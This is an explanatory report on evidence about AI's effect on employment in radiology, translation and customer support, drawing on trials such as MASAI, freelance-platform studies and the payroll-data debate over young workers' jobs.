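The FDA had cleared 1,041 AI devices for radiology by early 2026, according to *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), a CNN article reposted by the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab. Works in Progress reports that about 60% of radiology models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which make up a minority of American scans, and that accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on images from another hospital. Around 30% of US radiologists used AI routinely in 2025.

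A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images and the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) in which AI assistance cut reading time by 27%. If AI did that for every scan, it would save 0.36 × 0.27, or about 10% of a radiologist's week. With only 30% of radiologists using it, the saving across the profession would be about 3%, much smaller than a 25% rise in caseloads.

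Some radiologists could save much more time. Jeff Chang, who read 150 to 200 studies a night for years before co-founding the software company Rad AI, says that reporting used to take 75–80% of a radiologist's day. Rad AI makes a tool that drafts the conclusions of reports, which the company says saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift, or 11%, according to Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026). The estimated saving therefore depends a great deal on whose working day the assessor uses.

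Evidence from 2026 shows that the gains are uneven. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* followed the actual use of a tool that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. After the tool was introduced, each radiologist handled twice as many scans but did not read them any faster. The study suggests the tool may have improved workflow, though growth in the total number of scans could also explain some of the increase. Radiologists differed a lot in how often they agreed with the tool.

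AI makes some radiologists less accurate and slows others down. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) describes an experiment with 140 radiologists in which AI made some of them noticeably less accurate at reading chest X-rays. Neither experience nor familiarity with AI predicted who would benefit. Andrew Moriarity, a Michigan radiologist who is optimistic about AI, told Issue Number One that checking its output adds work and decisions to every day. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University told Imaging Technology News that detection tools can slow down radiologists, who must work out which findings are false.

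An average saving is therefore a poor guide to any one department, and a hospital that cut posts because of it could find that its remaining radiologists were slower than before. If AI takes the routine scans, trainees may not read enough of them to develop the judgement needed to check the AI.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Among careful tests of AI in radiology, the largest saving in reading time has come in breast screening. Most European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether one radiologist with AI support would often be enough. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual two readers or to screening with AI support.

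In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the image. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader. At that rate, 100 examinations take 110 readings instead of the 200 needed when two radiologists read each one, a cut of 45%, which is close to the 44% the trial reported.

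Screening with AI also found 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The main test was whether it led to more interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference, which headlines called a 12% cut, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The trial was designed to show that AI support was not much worse, allowing up to 20% more interval cancers, and it met that standard. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and the rate of false alarms stayed the same.

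Cheaper reading will not bring many more women to screening, because the state invites them by age. With an elasticity close to zero and 44% of the hours saved, the formula predicts that 56 of every 100 hours of screen reading will remain. Governments can add work by widening the age range, as new guidelines recommend. Breast radiologists are also scarce, so the freed hours can go to other patients. Jessie Gommers, the paper's lead author, suggested in AJMC that this might shorten waiting times. The trial measured readings rather than employment, so we cannot tell from it whether hospitals would train fewer breast radiologists once the shortage eased.

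The 44% does not automatically apply to other programmes. Denmark's national programme cut reading work by 33.5%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Programmes in which only one radiologist reads each mammogram have no second reading to cut.

### The rules that keep a doctor involved

Law and insurance also limit how far hospitals can replace radiologists, however capable the software is. Makers of assistive tools only have to show the FDA that their products match ones already on the market, because a licensed physician will read the scan and sign the report. Makers of tools that work alone must also show that the software will reject images it can't handle, such as blurry ones. If the developer retrains the model, the tool needs a new approval.

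Payment rules add another barrier. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read. A hospital that let software sign the reports would lose those payments.

A clinic that uses diagnostic software without physician review might lose its insurance against lawsuits. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers worry that one software fault could harm many patients at once. Many contracts now cover only interpretations that a physician has reviewed, and one insurer sells a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion", according to Works in Progress. The maker of IDx-DR, an eye-screening tool, addressed this by promising to compensate clinics for the software's errors if they used it exactly as its label prescribes. Other developers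 could do the same. Professional bodies can influence how the software is used by pressing for rules that require physician review.

The rules have begun to loosen in Europe. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara won the first European clearance for software that reports a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. Vara says that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, but its software will clear only those that look clearly normal. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, the company's main supporting study covered 463,094 women in Germany but tested AI as an aid to two human readers. Screening programmes do not have to adopt the software, and Vara does not expect them to do so immediately.

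### Whether demand or narrow tools explain the record

One interpretation of radiology is that growing demand keeps radiologists employed. As reading gets faster, doctors order more scans, and radiologists shift their time to work that software cannot do. The switch from film to digital and the unfilled vacancies both support this. The other interpretation is that the tools have been too narrow and the rules too strict to test Hinton's forecast properly, in which case the vacancies show only that AI has not yet done much of the work.

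The AI record so far fits the second interpretation better. Caseloads were rising by 25%, so a saving of a few percent could not have caused visible job losses, and the growth in radiologists' numbers and pay is little evidence of what would happen after a large saving. Demand may still be strong enough to absorb a large saving. The digital switch supports this, but screening programmes, where the state fixes the number of patients, are a reason to doubt it for at least part of the field.

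The two interpretations lead to different predictions once software can read most images alone. Image reading took up 36% of the hours of the hospital radiologists in the 2012 study. If they lost all of it, the number of scans would have to rise by 56% to keep them all employed, assuming their other work grew in proportion. American imaging grew by slightly more than that between 2000 and 2008. Many remote and night-shift radiologists may spend three-quarters of the day on reading and reporting, and for them the number of scans would have to quadruple. Their jobs would be the first to show whether demand can protect radiologists, so a hospital group that employs both kinds should forecast their jobs separately.

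## Comparing with translation and customer support

The radiology forecast depends on what happens once software can do the core of the job without a person. Software can already do much of translation this way, and the same change is under way in customer support, so both fields can be used to check a forecast for a newer tool. The assessor applies the forecast's method to translators or support agents as they were some years ago and sees whether it would have predicted what happened next.

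The official method would have failed for translators. In 2016 the United States had 68,200 interpreters and translators, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 18% growth to 80,300 by 2026, according to Slator, a news site for the language industry. In 2021 the Bureau still expected rapid growth because translation software had limits and demographic change was raising demand, according to *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). Both reasons were sensible, but the Bureau's *Interpreters and Translators* puts the 2025 count at 73,900, after two years of decline.

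### What Google Translate did to translators

Google launched Google Translate as a free web service in 2006 and released a phone app in 2010. Its early output was too rough for most professional uses, and the number of American translators kept growing. That growth doesn't show whether there would have been more translators without the tool. To study its effect, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, compared 695 local labour markets across the United States with different levels of Google Translate use. Translator employment did worse where people used the tool more.

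Job losses could also cause this pattern. If a town's only translation agency closes, for example, people there may turn to the free tool. Frey and Llanos-Paredes therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how much people use the tool but has no other way of affecting translators' jobs. They then looked only at the differences in use that this factor explains, which leaves out any that the job losses caused. They also ran placebo regressions, which repeat the calculation where the tool should have no effect, and report that both checks supported the negative relationship between use of the tool and translators' jobs.

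Frey estimates that machine translation prevented the creation of about 28,000 translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. Slator reports that the Bureau counted 78,300 interpreters and translators in 2023, so without machine translation there might have been about 106,000, roughly a third more. Because employers never created these jobs, the loss fell on people trying to enter the occupation.

The 28,000 figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. Interest in Google Translate only indirectly measures how much work people gave it. Translators also work for clients in other cities, so a company in Chicago that starts using the tool may stop hiring a translator in Ohio, and comparing places will miss some of these losses. Scaling up from local differences to a national total adds uncertainty.

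Machine translation also affected people who were not translators. In areas that used it heavily, fewer job advertisements asked for Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese in fields such as health care, education and customer service. The decline was milder in IT and engineering. This suggests that a tool built for one kind of work can affect other occupations too. A bilingual receptionist, for example, may have lost part of her advantage in the job market even though no one had listed her as exposed.

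Studies that looked only at vacancies were more optimistic. The OECD's *Not lost in translation* tracked online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. Lightcast, which supplied the data, concluded in *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) that translation apps had not reduced the number of postings. In June 2024, Michigan Public (2024) was still reporting that the predicted mass loss of translator jobs had not happened. None of this contradicts Frey and Llanos-Paredes, because vacancies can hold steady when they would otherwise have grown. Vacancies also leave out most freelance work, where losses were about to appear.

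### Job numbers since the tools improved

In 2016 and 2017, about five years before ChatGPT, Google moved its translation service to neural networks, which translate whole sentences and produce much more fluent text. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, uses that change as a natural experiment to study a large online labour market. It finds that sales of human translation fell, both across the market and for individual translators.

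American job numbers began to fall later. They went from 78,300 in 2023 to 75,300 in 2024 and 73,900 in 2025, according to O*NET's *Colorado Employment Trends*. Self-employed people made up 32% of the total in 2023 and 28% in 2025, or about 25,100 and 20,700 people. That drop of 4,400 accounts for the whole decline, while the number of employees hardly changed. The percentages are rounded, so the true drop in self-employment could be several hundred higher or lower.

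Employed translators' share of US employment has also fallen over a longer period. It is almost 20% below its peak, according to FT's *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a newsletter on AI and work whose figures cover only employees. Those figures combine translators, who write, with interpreters, who speak or sign. The Bureau expects more work for sign-language interpreters on video calls, so the decline for translators alone is probably larger.

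Relative pay has also fallen. The median interpreter or translator earned 25% more than the median American worker in 2016 and 18% more in 2025 ($60,170 against $50,980). The Bureau now projects employment growth of 2% by 2035, partly because it says computers cannot yet match human translators in most cases. It gave much the same reason for the forecast that failed.

### Post-editing

In post-editing, a machine translates the text and a person corrects the result. Agencies that connect clients with freelancers have moved much of their work to this method and cut their rates. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told the FT that one large agency used to offer $5 per minute of video and now offers $1.50. He would have to work 3.3 times as fast to earn the same per hour. A translator of legal and financial texts described cuts of about 50% per word, which would mean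 working twice as fast.

Translators doubt that a careful person can work that fast. They have to read the original and the machine's version side by side, which Mark Rawson, who works between Chinese and English, called "two or three times harder than pure translation work". Many experienced translators refuse post-editing, and people with less skill take it on. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) blames the technology less than the way companies introduce it, with agencies imposing poorly paid post-editing on translators who have no say. The same paper finds that the cheaper end of the market is the most threatened, while jobs on the technical side of the language industry look fairly healthy.

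Machine translation took over the expert part of the job, finding the words that carry a meaning into another language, and left checking, which more people can do. Autor and Thompson's model, described in the section on tasks, predicts that such a change lowers pay and increases the number of workers. Translators' pay did fall, but so did their number. This is probably because machine translation also replaced whole assignments, as customers who are satisfied with its output don't pay anyone to correct it. The FT reports that more companies are starting to drop the human check altogether.

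Translators report similar changes. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) analyses a survey that Quebec's professional order of translators sent to its roughly 2,750 members in November 2025. More respondents agreed than disagreed that their work had moved from translating towards post-editing, and many reported losing work. Of 197 respondents, 29.4% were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI and another 17.8% were undecided. Overall, though, the largest group (44%) had mixed feelings, and over a quarter were positive.

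Only 175 members finished the survey, so it may overrepresent people with strong views. Nearly half had worked for more than 20 years, and the survey could not include people who had already left. The most worrying answers concern beginners. Of the 48 respondents who could supervise a student placement, 23 were less willing than before or no longer willing, and 7 were more willing. Training is shrinking elsewhere too. One of the best-known American translation schools, in Monterey, announced in 2025 that it would end its in-person graduate programmes in 2027, and many people in the profession blamed AI.

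*Love's labour's found?* (Penet, Walker and Lambert, 2026) examined answers from 216 freelance translators in Britain, collected in October 2023. The translators were particularly unhappy with their earnings and prospects, yet most still found the work fulfilling. That helps explain why rates can fall for years before the number of translators drops much, because people who love their work will accept less for it. An assessor who tracks only headcount will be late to notice the fall in rates.

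China relies more on machine translation. Machines alone handle nearly 30% of companies' translation jobs there, and about 40% use machine translation followed by post-editing, according to the Chinese newspaper report *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026). The industry's output fell in 2025, although the official count leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation, but the number of people who translate grew by 0.9% a year, to about 6.9 million. Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, said that no reputable publisher prints raw machine output.

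### Freelance platforms after ChatGPT

Online marketplaces for freelancers record every advertised job and payment, and workers there have no long contracts to protect them, so changes in demand appear quickly. Economists could compare these records before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Freelance work was also changing for other reasons as companies adjusted after the pandemic, so the studies compare exposed freelancers or jobs with others that ChatGPT could do little to replace.

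Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, matched translators with freelancers in construction design who had similar records, for a sample of 2,276 people, and compared how the two groups' earnings changed. Xiang Hui and co-authors similarly compared people who write, edit and proofread with freelancers in less exposed occupations. Demirci and co-authors counted advertised jobs instead of following people, and compared writing and coding jobs with more manual ones. Teutloff and co-authors sorted advertisements into 116 groups of skills, judged which groups ChatGPT could substitute for, and compared demand with the trend they expected without it.

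| Study | What changed after ChatGPT | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues | Translators' earnings from translation jobs | −29.7% |
| Hui and co-authors | Monthly jobs and earnings in writing occupations | −2% and −5.2% |
| Demirci and co-authors | Advertised jobs in writing and coding | −21% |
| Teutloff and co-authors | Advertised jobs for replaceable skills such as writing and translation | −20% to −50% |

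The 2% and 50% figures come from studies that measured different things. Hui and co-authors averaged over everyone in the exposed occupations in the first months, when many clients had not yet tried the tool. The drop in advertisements is larger partly because small, quick jobs disappeared first, and Teutloff and co-authors found the steepest fall in jobs lasting one to three weeks. The comparison groups may also have changed. Clients who saved money on writing could have spent it on other freelancers, which would make the loss look bigger than it was. Displaced writers who moved into other fields could have lowered earnings there, which would make the loss look smaller.

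Hui and co-authors found that freelancers with the best past ratings lost at least as much as the others. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) is more cautious, since the effect on high-quality workers was not always statistically significant. It also describes a study in which translators' earnings fell without any significant change in prices. So translators on open platforms mostly lost assignments, whereas those who work through agencies kept more of their assignments but at lower rates. Measuring both kinds of loss requires tracking rates and the number of jobs.

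All these studies cover the first year or so, but the raw numbers kept falling after that. New translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT came out, according to an Oxford Internet Institute index that the FT cites. That figure has no comparison group, so part of the drop may be due to the general slowdown in online freelancing.

### An assistant for support agents

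The best evidence on AI in customer support comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, who studied the call-centre assistant mentioned earlier. A company that sells business software gave it to its support agents in stages over several months. In any given month, the researchers could compare agents who already had the assistant with colleagues still waiting for it, and each agent with their own earlier record. The staggered start helped them separate the assistant's effect from general changes, such as an easier batch of customer problems, which would have affected both groups.

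The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which agents could ignore. More than 5,000 agents took part. The number of problems they solved per hour rose by 14% in the 2023 version of the study and 15% in the published version. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites the 2023 version. Novices gained about 30%, while the most skilled agents did not get faster.

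The developer had trained the tool on past chats to favour the habits of the best agents. It therefore gave beginners advice that they would otherwise have picked up on the job, and after two months with the tool they did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. The best agents had little to learn from a copy of their own methods, and their experience is now worth less to the employer.

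The study measured output per hour, not how many people the company employed. If the number of enquiries stayed the same, the 100-person support centre would need 87 people after a 15% gain. The assistant only advised human agents, so the result is little help in assessing a chatbot that answers customers itself, where the saving comes from enquiries that never reach a person.

### Salesforce and the Philippines

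Salesforce, an American software company, uses the second kind of tool. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had cut 4,000 of its roughly 9,000 customer support roles, or 44%, because AI agents were doing the work. By comparison, the chatbot in the support centre example saved 30% of the hours.

Salesforce sells the AI agents that Benioff credited, so the cut also advertised its product. The company said it had moved hundreds of the affected workers to other departments, so fewer than 4,000 lost their jobs. The cut also does not show that service stayed as good, and some other companies had to hire people back, as the section on introducing tools describes.

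Outsourcing jobs in the Philippines, where American companies send much of their telephone support, have nearly doubled since 2016, to about 2 million in 2025. Rogelberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, attributed this growth to companies buying more support as it gets cheaper. Slok also pointed to Philippine unemployment, which fell from 9% in 2021 to about 5% in July 2026. But 2021 was a pandemic year, and unemployment would probably have fallen anyway.

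In 2022 the Philippine outsourcing industry association expected the industry to have 2.5 million jobs by 2028. It now expects between 1.85 million and 2.14 million, according to Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox*, which puts employment in 2025 at 1.90 million. The low end would be a decline from 2025, and the high end is 360,000 jobs below the earlier forecast. These figures include back-office and IT work, so they are only a rough guide to call centres.

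Revenue is growing faster than employment, which providers attribute to more automation and to clients increasingly paying for results instead of hours. The gap between the two growth rates narrowed from 1.0 percentage point in 2023 to 0.6 points in 2025, and is forecast to widen to 1.7 points in 2026. A forecast for a single year is weak evidence of a turning point.

Unions say the official figures miss some job losses. Philippine employers can place staff on "floating status", which suspends them without work for up to six months but does not dismiss them. About 400 Wipro employees in Cebu were in this position late in 2025, and the company cited poor performance. Workers accuse the American outsourcing firm TTEC of doing the same to at least 1,500 people after the telephone company Verizon ended its contract. Nobody has shown that AI caused either case, but workers suspended this way can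 still appear in the employment figures.

### Four points of comparison

Tolerance for mistakes varies more within each occupation than between them. A clumsy translation is good enough for a shopper reading a product listing but not for a court reading a contract. Translation buyers often cannot read one of the two languages, and experts in Colliander's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (2026) say the mistakes that matter become harder to see as the machine's text becomes more natural. In customer support, a wrong answer tends to lead to a second call, so the company finds out. Companies learn from translation failures too, and Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025* describes customers returning to human translators after AI-only work went wrong. Among firms and freelancers using these tools, 90–98% still do some post-editing.

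An assessor can therefore ask what share of the work could go out with a mistake in it, and who would notice. Neither translation nor customer support can show how fast a new tool's error rate will fall. The CIOL, Britain's institute for linguists, warns its members in *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026) that their old message that AI is poor at non-European languages is probably out of date for a growing number of these languages.

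**Employment status.** Many translators are freelancers (53% of those who answered in Quebec), which is probably why the recent American decline appears entirely among the self-employed. Translators interviewed for *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) described very different effects depending on their terms of work. In Egypt, the market for one-off translations of academic manuscripts into English was disappearing. An in-house translator, by contrast, was dealing with freelance agencies that handed in text plainly written by AI.

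Support agents usually have an employer, but it is often a contractor that depends on one client, which can leave them in nearly as weak a position as freelancers. An assessor can compare a new field with translation and customer support to judge how soon losses will arrive and whether they will show up in rates, cancelled contracts or payroll. The comparison does not help much in estimating the size of the losses.

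**Growth of demand.** Cheaper translation greatly increased the amount of text being translated. Google Translate now handles about a trillion words a month, which would take some 19 million full-time translators working at a normal professional pace of 2,500 words a day. *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2018) found that introducing machine translation on a large online marketplace raised exports there by 17.5%. Almost none of the new translation became work for translators, because the machine could do it by itself.

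The demand formula from the previous section would have been badly wrong for translation. If post-editing halves the hours per word and wages are 80% of the cost, demand needs an elasticity of only about 1.4 to keep every translator employed, and the number of words translated has grown by far more than that implies. The mistake would be to assume that people do some of the work on every extra word, as radiologists do on every extra scan. Revenue also grew less than the number of words. In the American translation industry it rose about 10%, from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021 by Frey's figures, while consumer prices rose about 18%.

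Customer support employment in the Philippines is growing, but the source of the growth is harder to identify. A Filipino agent earns between about $243 and $1,948 a month, against an average of $2,866 for American agents, so some of the new jobs were moved from the United States. AI may speed up this shift. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested to Rogelberg that companies can hire across borders more easily when software lowers the language barrier. Growth in the Philippines therefore shouldn't reassure an American town that is about to lose a call centre, and it doesn't show how total demand for support is changing.

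In translation, the people who lost most were those who never entered the profession and those who were paid by the job, while everyone else who needs to read something in another language gained. At Salesforce, the loss fell on existing employees. In the Philippines, it has so far fallen on workers without assignments. If the new forecast is right, several hundred thousand people will also miss out on jobs they would have found there. In customer support, the AI assistant helped beginners most, which should make them more attractive to hire, but higher productivity doesn't guarantee that employers will want more of them. Payroll records show employment of young support workers falling, and a later section examines whether AI is the cause.

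Translation is also an extreme case. It is very close to what a language model does internally, as the FT newsletter points out, and customers can use the tool without going through a professional. Translation is therefore a good guide to tools with both features, but a poor one to work that needs someone physically present or a legally required signature. Customer support has a record of only three or four years, and a company that cut staff in 2025 may not yet know what it lost by doing so.

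The translation and customer support cases can both help forecast how the drafting tool from the first section will affect paralegals. A lawyer has to sign each filed document and mistakes in it are expensive, so the firm will keep a person on the work, as buyers of legal translation do. Most paralegals are employees, which suggests that the firm will cut jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled and that its outside contractors will lose work before its staff do. Lower fees may bring in new clients, but a person who wants a simple will can also ask a chatbot instead of calling the firm. The forecast should count only the extra documents that a paralegal would still work on.

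## Testing whether the tool caused the job losses

Once a tool is in use, an assessor can compare the forecast with what happens to jobs. Employers also cut jobs when sales drop, when borrowing gets more expensive or when they have hired too many people, so a fall in employment after the tool arrives does not show that the tool caused it. The assessor has to estimate how many people the employer would have on staff if it had never bought the tool.

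### A comparison inside one company

Suppose the company with the 100-agent support centre runs a second centre of the same size and gives the chatbot to only one of them. A year later, the centre with the chatbot has 80 agents and the other has 90, because the company has cut hiring at both. The chatbot's effect is the 10-agent difference between the centres, not the full drop of 20.

That holds only if headcount at the two centres was changing at the same rate beforehand. If the centre with the chatbot was already losing five more agents a year than the other, the chatbot accounts for only about five of the ten. Economists call this comparison of earlier trends a check on pre-trends. It needs at least two years of monthly headcounts, because one year isn't enough to tell a trend from a seasonal dip.

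The assessor also needs hiring figures. Suppose 30 agents leave each centre in a normal year, and the company replaces 20 of them at the centre without the chatbot but only 10 at the centre with it. The company has dismissed nobody, so an assessor who counted only dismissals would find that the chatbot had no effect. The ten missing jobs would have gone to people who never worked there, many of them young, so the assessor should split the figures by age as well. Experienced agents make a useful comparison group because a bad year for the company affects them too.

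Finally, the assessor needs a record of how much work the tool does. If the chatbot resolves 2% of enquiries and the centre has lost 10% of its agents, most of the losses had some other cause, or the company cut jobs early in the hope that the chatbot would improve.

### The payroll study

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) made this kind of comparison for the whole United States in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. The paper is the source of the 19% employment gap among 22- to 25-year-olds in the opening section, and most of the debate about AI and jobs is about it. They used ADP payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure score and divided them into five groups. They then compared young workers in exposed occupations with young workers in less exposed ones, and with older workers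 in the exposed occupations.

The gap was 15% a year earlier, in the data to July 2025. It hardly shows in total employment because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4% after November 2022, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

The rate at which young workers left or lost exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs, so the gap comes from hiring. In California, however, Hyman and colleagues found signs of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

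To get closer to actual use, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Claude, which Anthropic had sorted by whether people handed a task to the AI or worked on it together. Where people mostly handed tasks over, young workers' employment grew more slowly, by about 10 points for each standard deviation of such use. The effect shrank steadily with age. Use that complemented the worker was not linked to slower growth. The fall in employment was also sharpest in the states that use Claude most, though these states differ from the others in many ways. ADP hides firms' names, so nobody could check whether the employers that bought AI were the ones that stopped hiring.

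### Rival explanations

Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates for the gap, while other critics blamed over-hiring by technology firms, remote work or the after-effects of the pandemic. These are serious alternative explanations. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and two papers that SIEPR reviews find that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall between those two events. Remote work can make beginners less attractive to hire because they learn more slowly away from their colleagues.

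Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by adding them to the comparison one at a time. For firms with records back to 2018, the table shows how far job growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind growth in the least exposed fifth.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 points |
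| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. However, the measure of rate sensitivity predates 2020 and works best for industries that make goods, so it could miss an effect on office jobs. Over-hiring in technology doesn't explain much either. Leaving out technology firms reduces the gap from 19.3 to 16.6 points in a slightly different sample.

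The main difficulty is separating the effect of AI from that of education, because exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs. Controlling for education halves the gap, and with all three controls the gap could be due to chance. If graduate jobs are scarce because AI does what graduates learned at university, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect, and the larger estimate is better. The smaller estimate is better if the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared. The gap persists among occupations with few graduates, which is some evidence that AI is a cause.

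Young workers' employment in the most and least exposed occupations did not follow parallel trends before November 2022. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, during the pandemic, and have lost about 30 points since. Roughly 13 of those 30 points reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 were lost after November 2022, when the exposed jobs had already returned to their pre-pandemic position. A correction for over-hiring should have stopped at that position.

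A slump could have prolonged the job losses. Torsten Slok of Apollo argues that young people are struggling because firms are neither hiring nor firing much. Meng and Chen (2026) report in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* that their earlier work found similar relative falls during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, when there was no generative AI.

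### The reply about timing

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, responded to the critics by making a stricter comparison between exposed and less exposed young workers inside the same firm. This cancels out anything that affects the whole firm, such as falling sales. In this comparison, the decline becomes clear only in 2024. They concluded that the earlier decline was at least partly due to other causes.

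If AI caused the job losses, a start in 2024 is more plausible than one in late 2022. ChatGPT was new in 2022 and few companies had built anything on it, but by 2024 the models were better and more firms were using them. However, the best argument for dating the effect to 2024 depends on the within-firm estimate, which has proved the least stable. In the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to occupations. For the most exposed fifth, the same method now gives a fall of about 5%, which could be chance (p = 0.26), compared with about 11% in the estimate from a year earlier. The next most exposed fifth still shows a fall of about 12%.

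### Other records of the same jobs

ADP's customers are larger than the average employer, and its payroll data overrepresent exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared the data with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large household survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the payroll data show a gap of 13.2 points for young workers, while the survey shows 2.2 points, which could be chance. The two sources agree in professional, information and financial services (23.1 and 21.3 points). Most of the disagreement is in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers well ahead of less exposed ones. Changes in how the Bureau weights responses account for some of this. The payroll study is therefore much weaker evidence about a tool for hospital clerks than about a tool for an insurer.

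Government records provide the most useful independent check. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that employers report wages to state agencies every quarter, and the Census Bureau links these reports into a database of workers and employers. Tucker's *You’re (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses these records to track employment among 22- to 24-year-olds and ranks each industry in each state by exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth of these state industries, their employment fell 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT came out, while employment in less exposed industries was stable. Most of the fall came from a drop in hiring, which began immediately.

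Tucker estimates that interest-rate policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative fall. If so, AI and other factors would account for the remaining fall of around 9%. Some of the trends also shifted around the start of the pandemic, and hiring dropped as soon as ChatGPT appeared, which is surprisingly fast for companies that had barely tried it. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but this isn't reassuring. The rate is hires divided by employees, so with fewer employees, fewer hires produce the same rate.

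Industry records can also show higher employment where exposure is greater. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* describes work by Johnston and Makridis, who compared each local industry with the same industry in other states. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, output was about 7% higher and employment about 4% higher. This doesn't contradict Tucker, since an industry can grow while hiring fewer beginners, but it is a reason not to treat the loss of entry-level jobs as a loss of jobs overall.

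### The Danish study

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked data on which Danish workers use AI to data on their employers. According to SIEPR, they found that AI had reorganised people's tasks and time but had so far had no effect on employment, hours or earnings. Young people's employment declined in Denmark too. If AI were the cause, the decline should be concentrated in workplaces that encourage staff to use AI, but Meng and Chen note that it is not.

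The Danish figures imply that at most about a third of the time saved with AI can have become lost jobs for young people, provided that workers who used AI because of encouragement saved as much time as the average user. Users saved about 2.8% of their working time, and Meng and Chen calculate that encouragement raised the share of workers using AI by about 35 percentage points. Encouraged workplaces therefore saved about 1% more of their hours than the others (0.35 × 2.8%), and would have about 1% fewer jobs if employers had turned all of that into job cuts. The estimates are consistent with a fall of at most 0.33 points in the share of young workers, which is around 8%, or a loss of about 0.36% of all jobs.

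Comparing employers by how much they use AI can mislead because employers choose whether to adopt it, and those that do may already be growing. SIEPR cites a study in which employment at firms that adopted AI grew by 10% over the next two years, but this doesn't show that adopting AI creates jobs. An employer may also stop hiring before it has a tool because it expects to get one. Small time savings from chatbots are a poor guide to the effects of agents that finish whole pieces of work.

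### What a finding of no effect can rule out

Most comparisons of occupations more and less exposed to AI find no clear fall in total employment, but they could have missed some job losses. Meng and Chen asked how large a loss could have gone undetected.

Meng and Chen began with American workers' reports of their own AI use. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, workers used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their hours and said it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their work time. For the dates in the main comparison, each hour of use saved 0.36 hours, or about 22 minutes. If employers turned all the saved time into fewer jobs, which Meng and Chen call full conversion, an occupation that used AI for ten more of every hundred work hours would lose about 3.6% of its jobs.

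Next they reran a comparison by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, using the government's monthly household survey. From early 2022 to early 2026, employment in the exposed occupations grew about 1.3% more than in the comparison group. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% less to nearly 8% more, so the exposed occupations could have done either worse or better than the comparison group.

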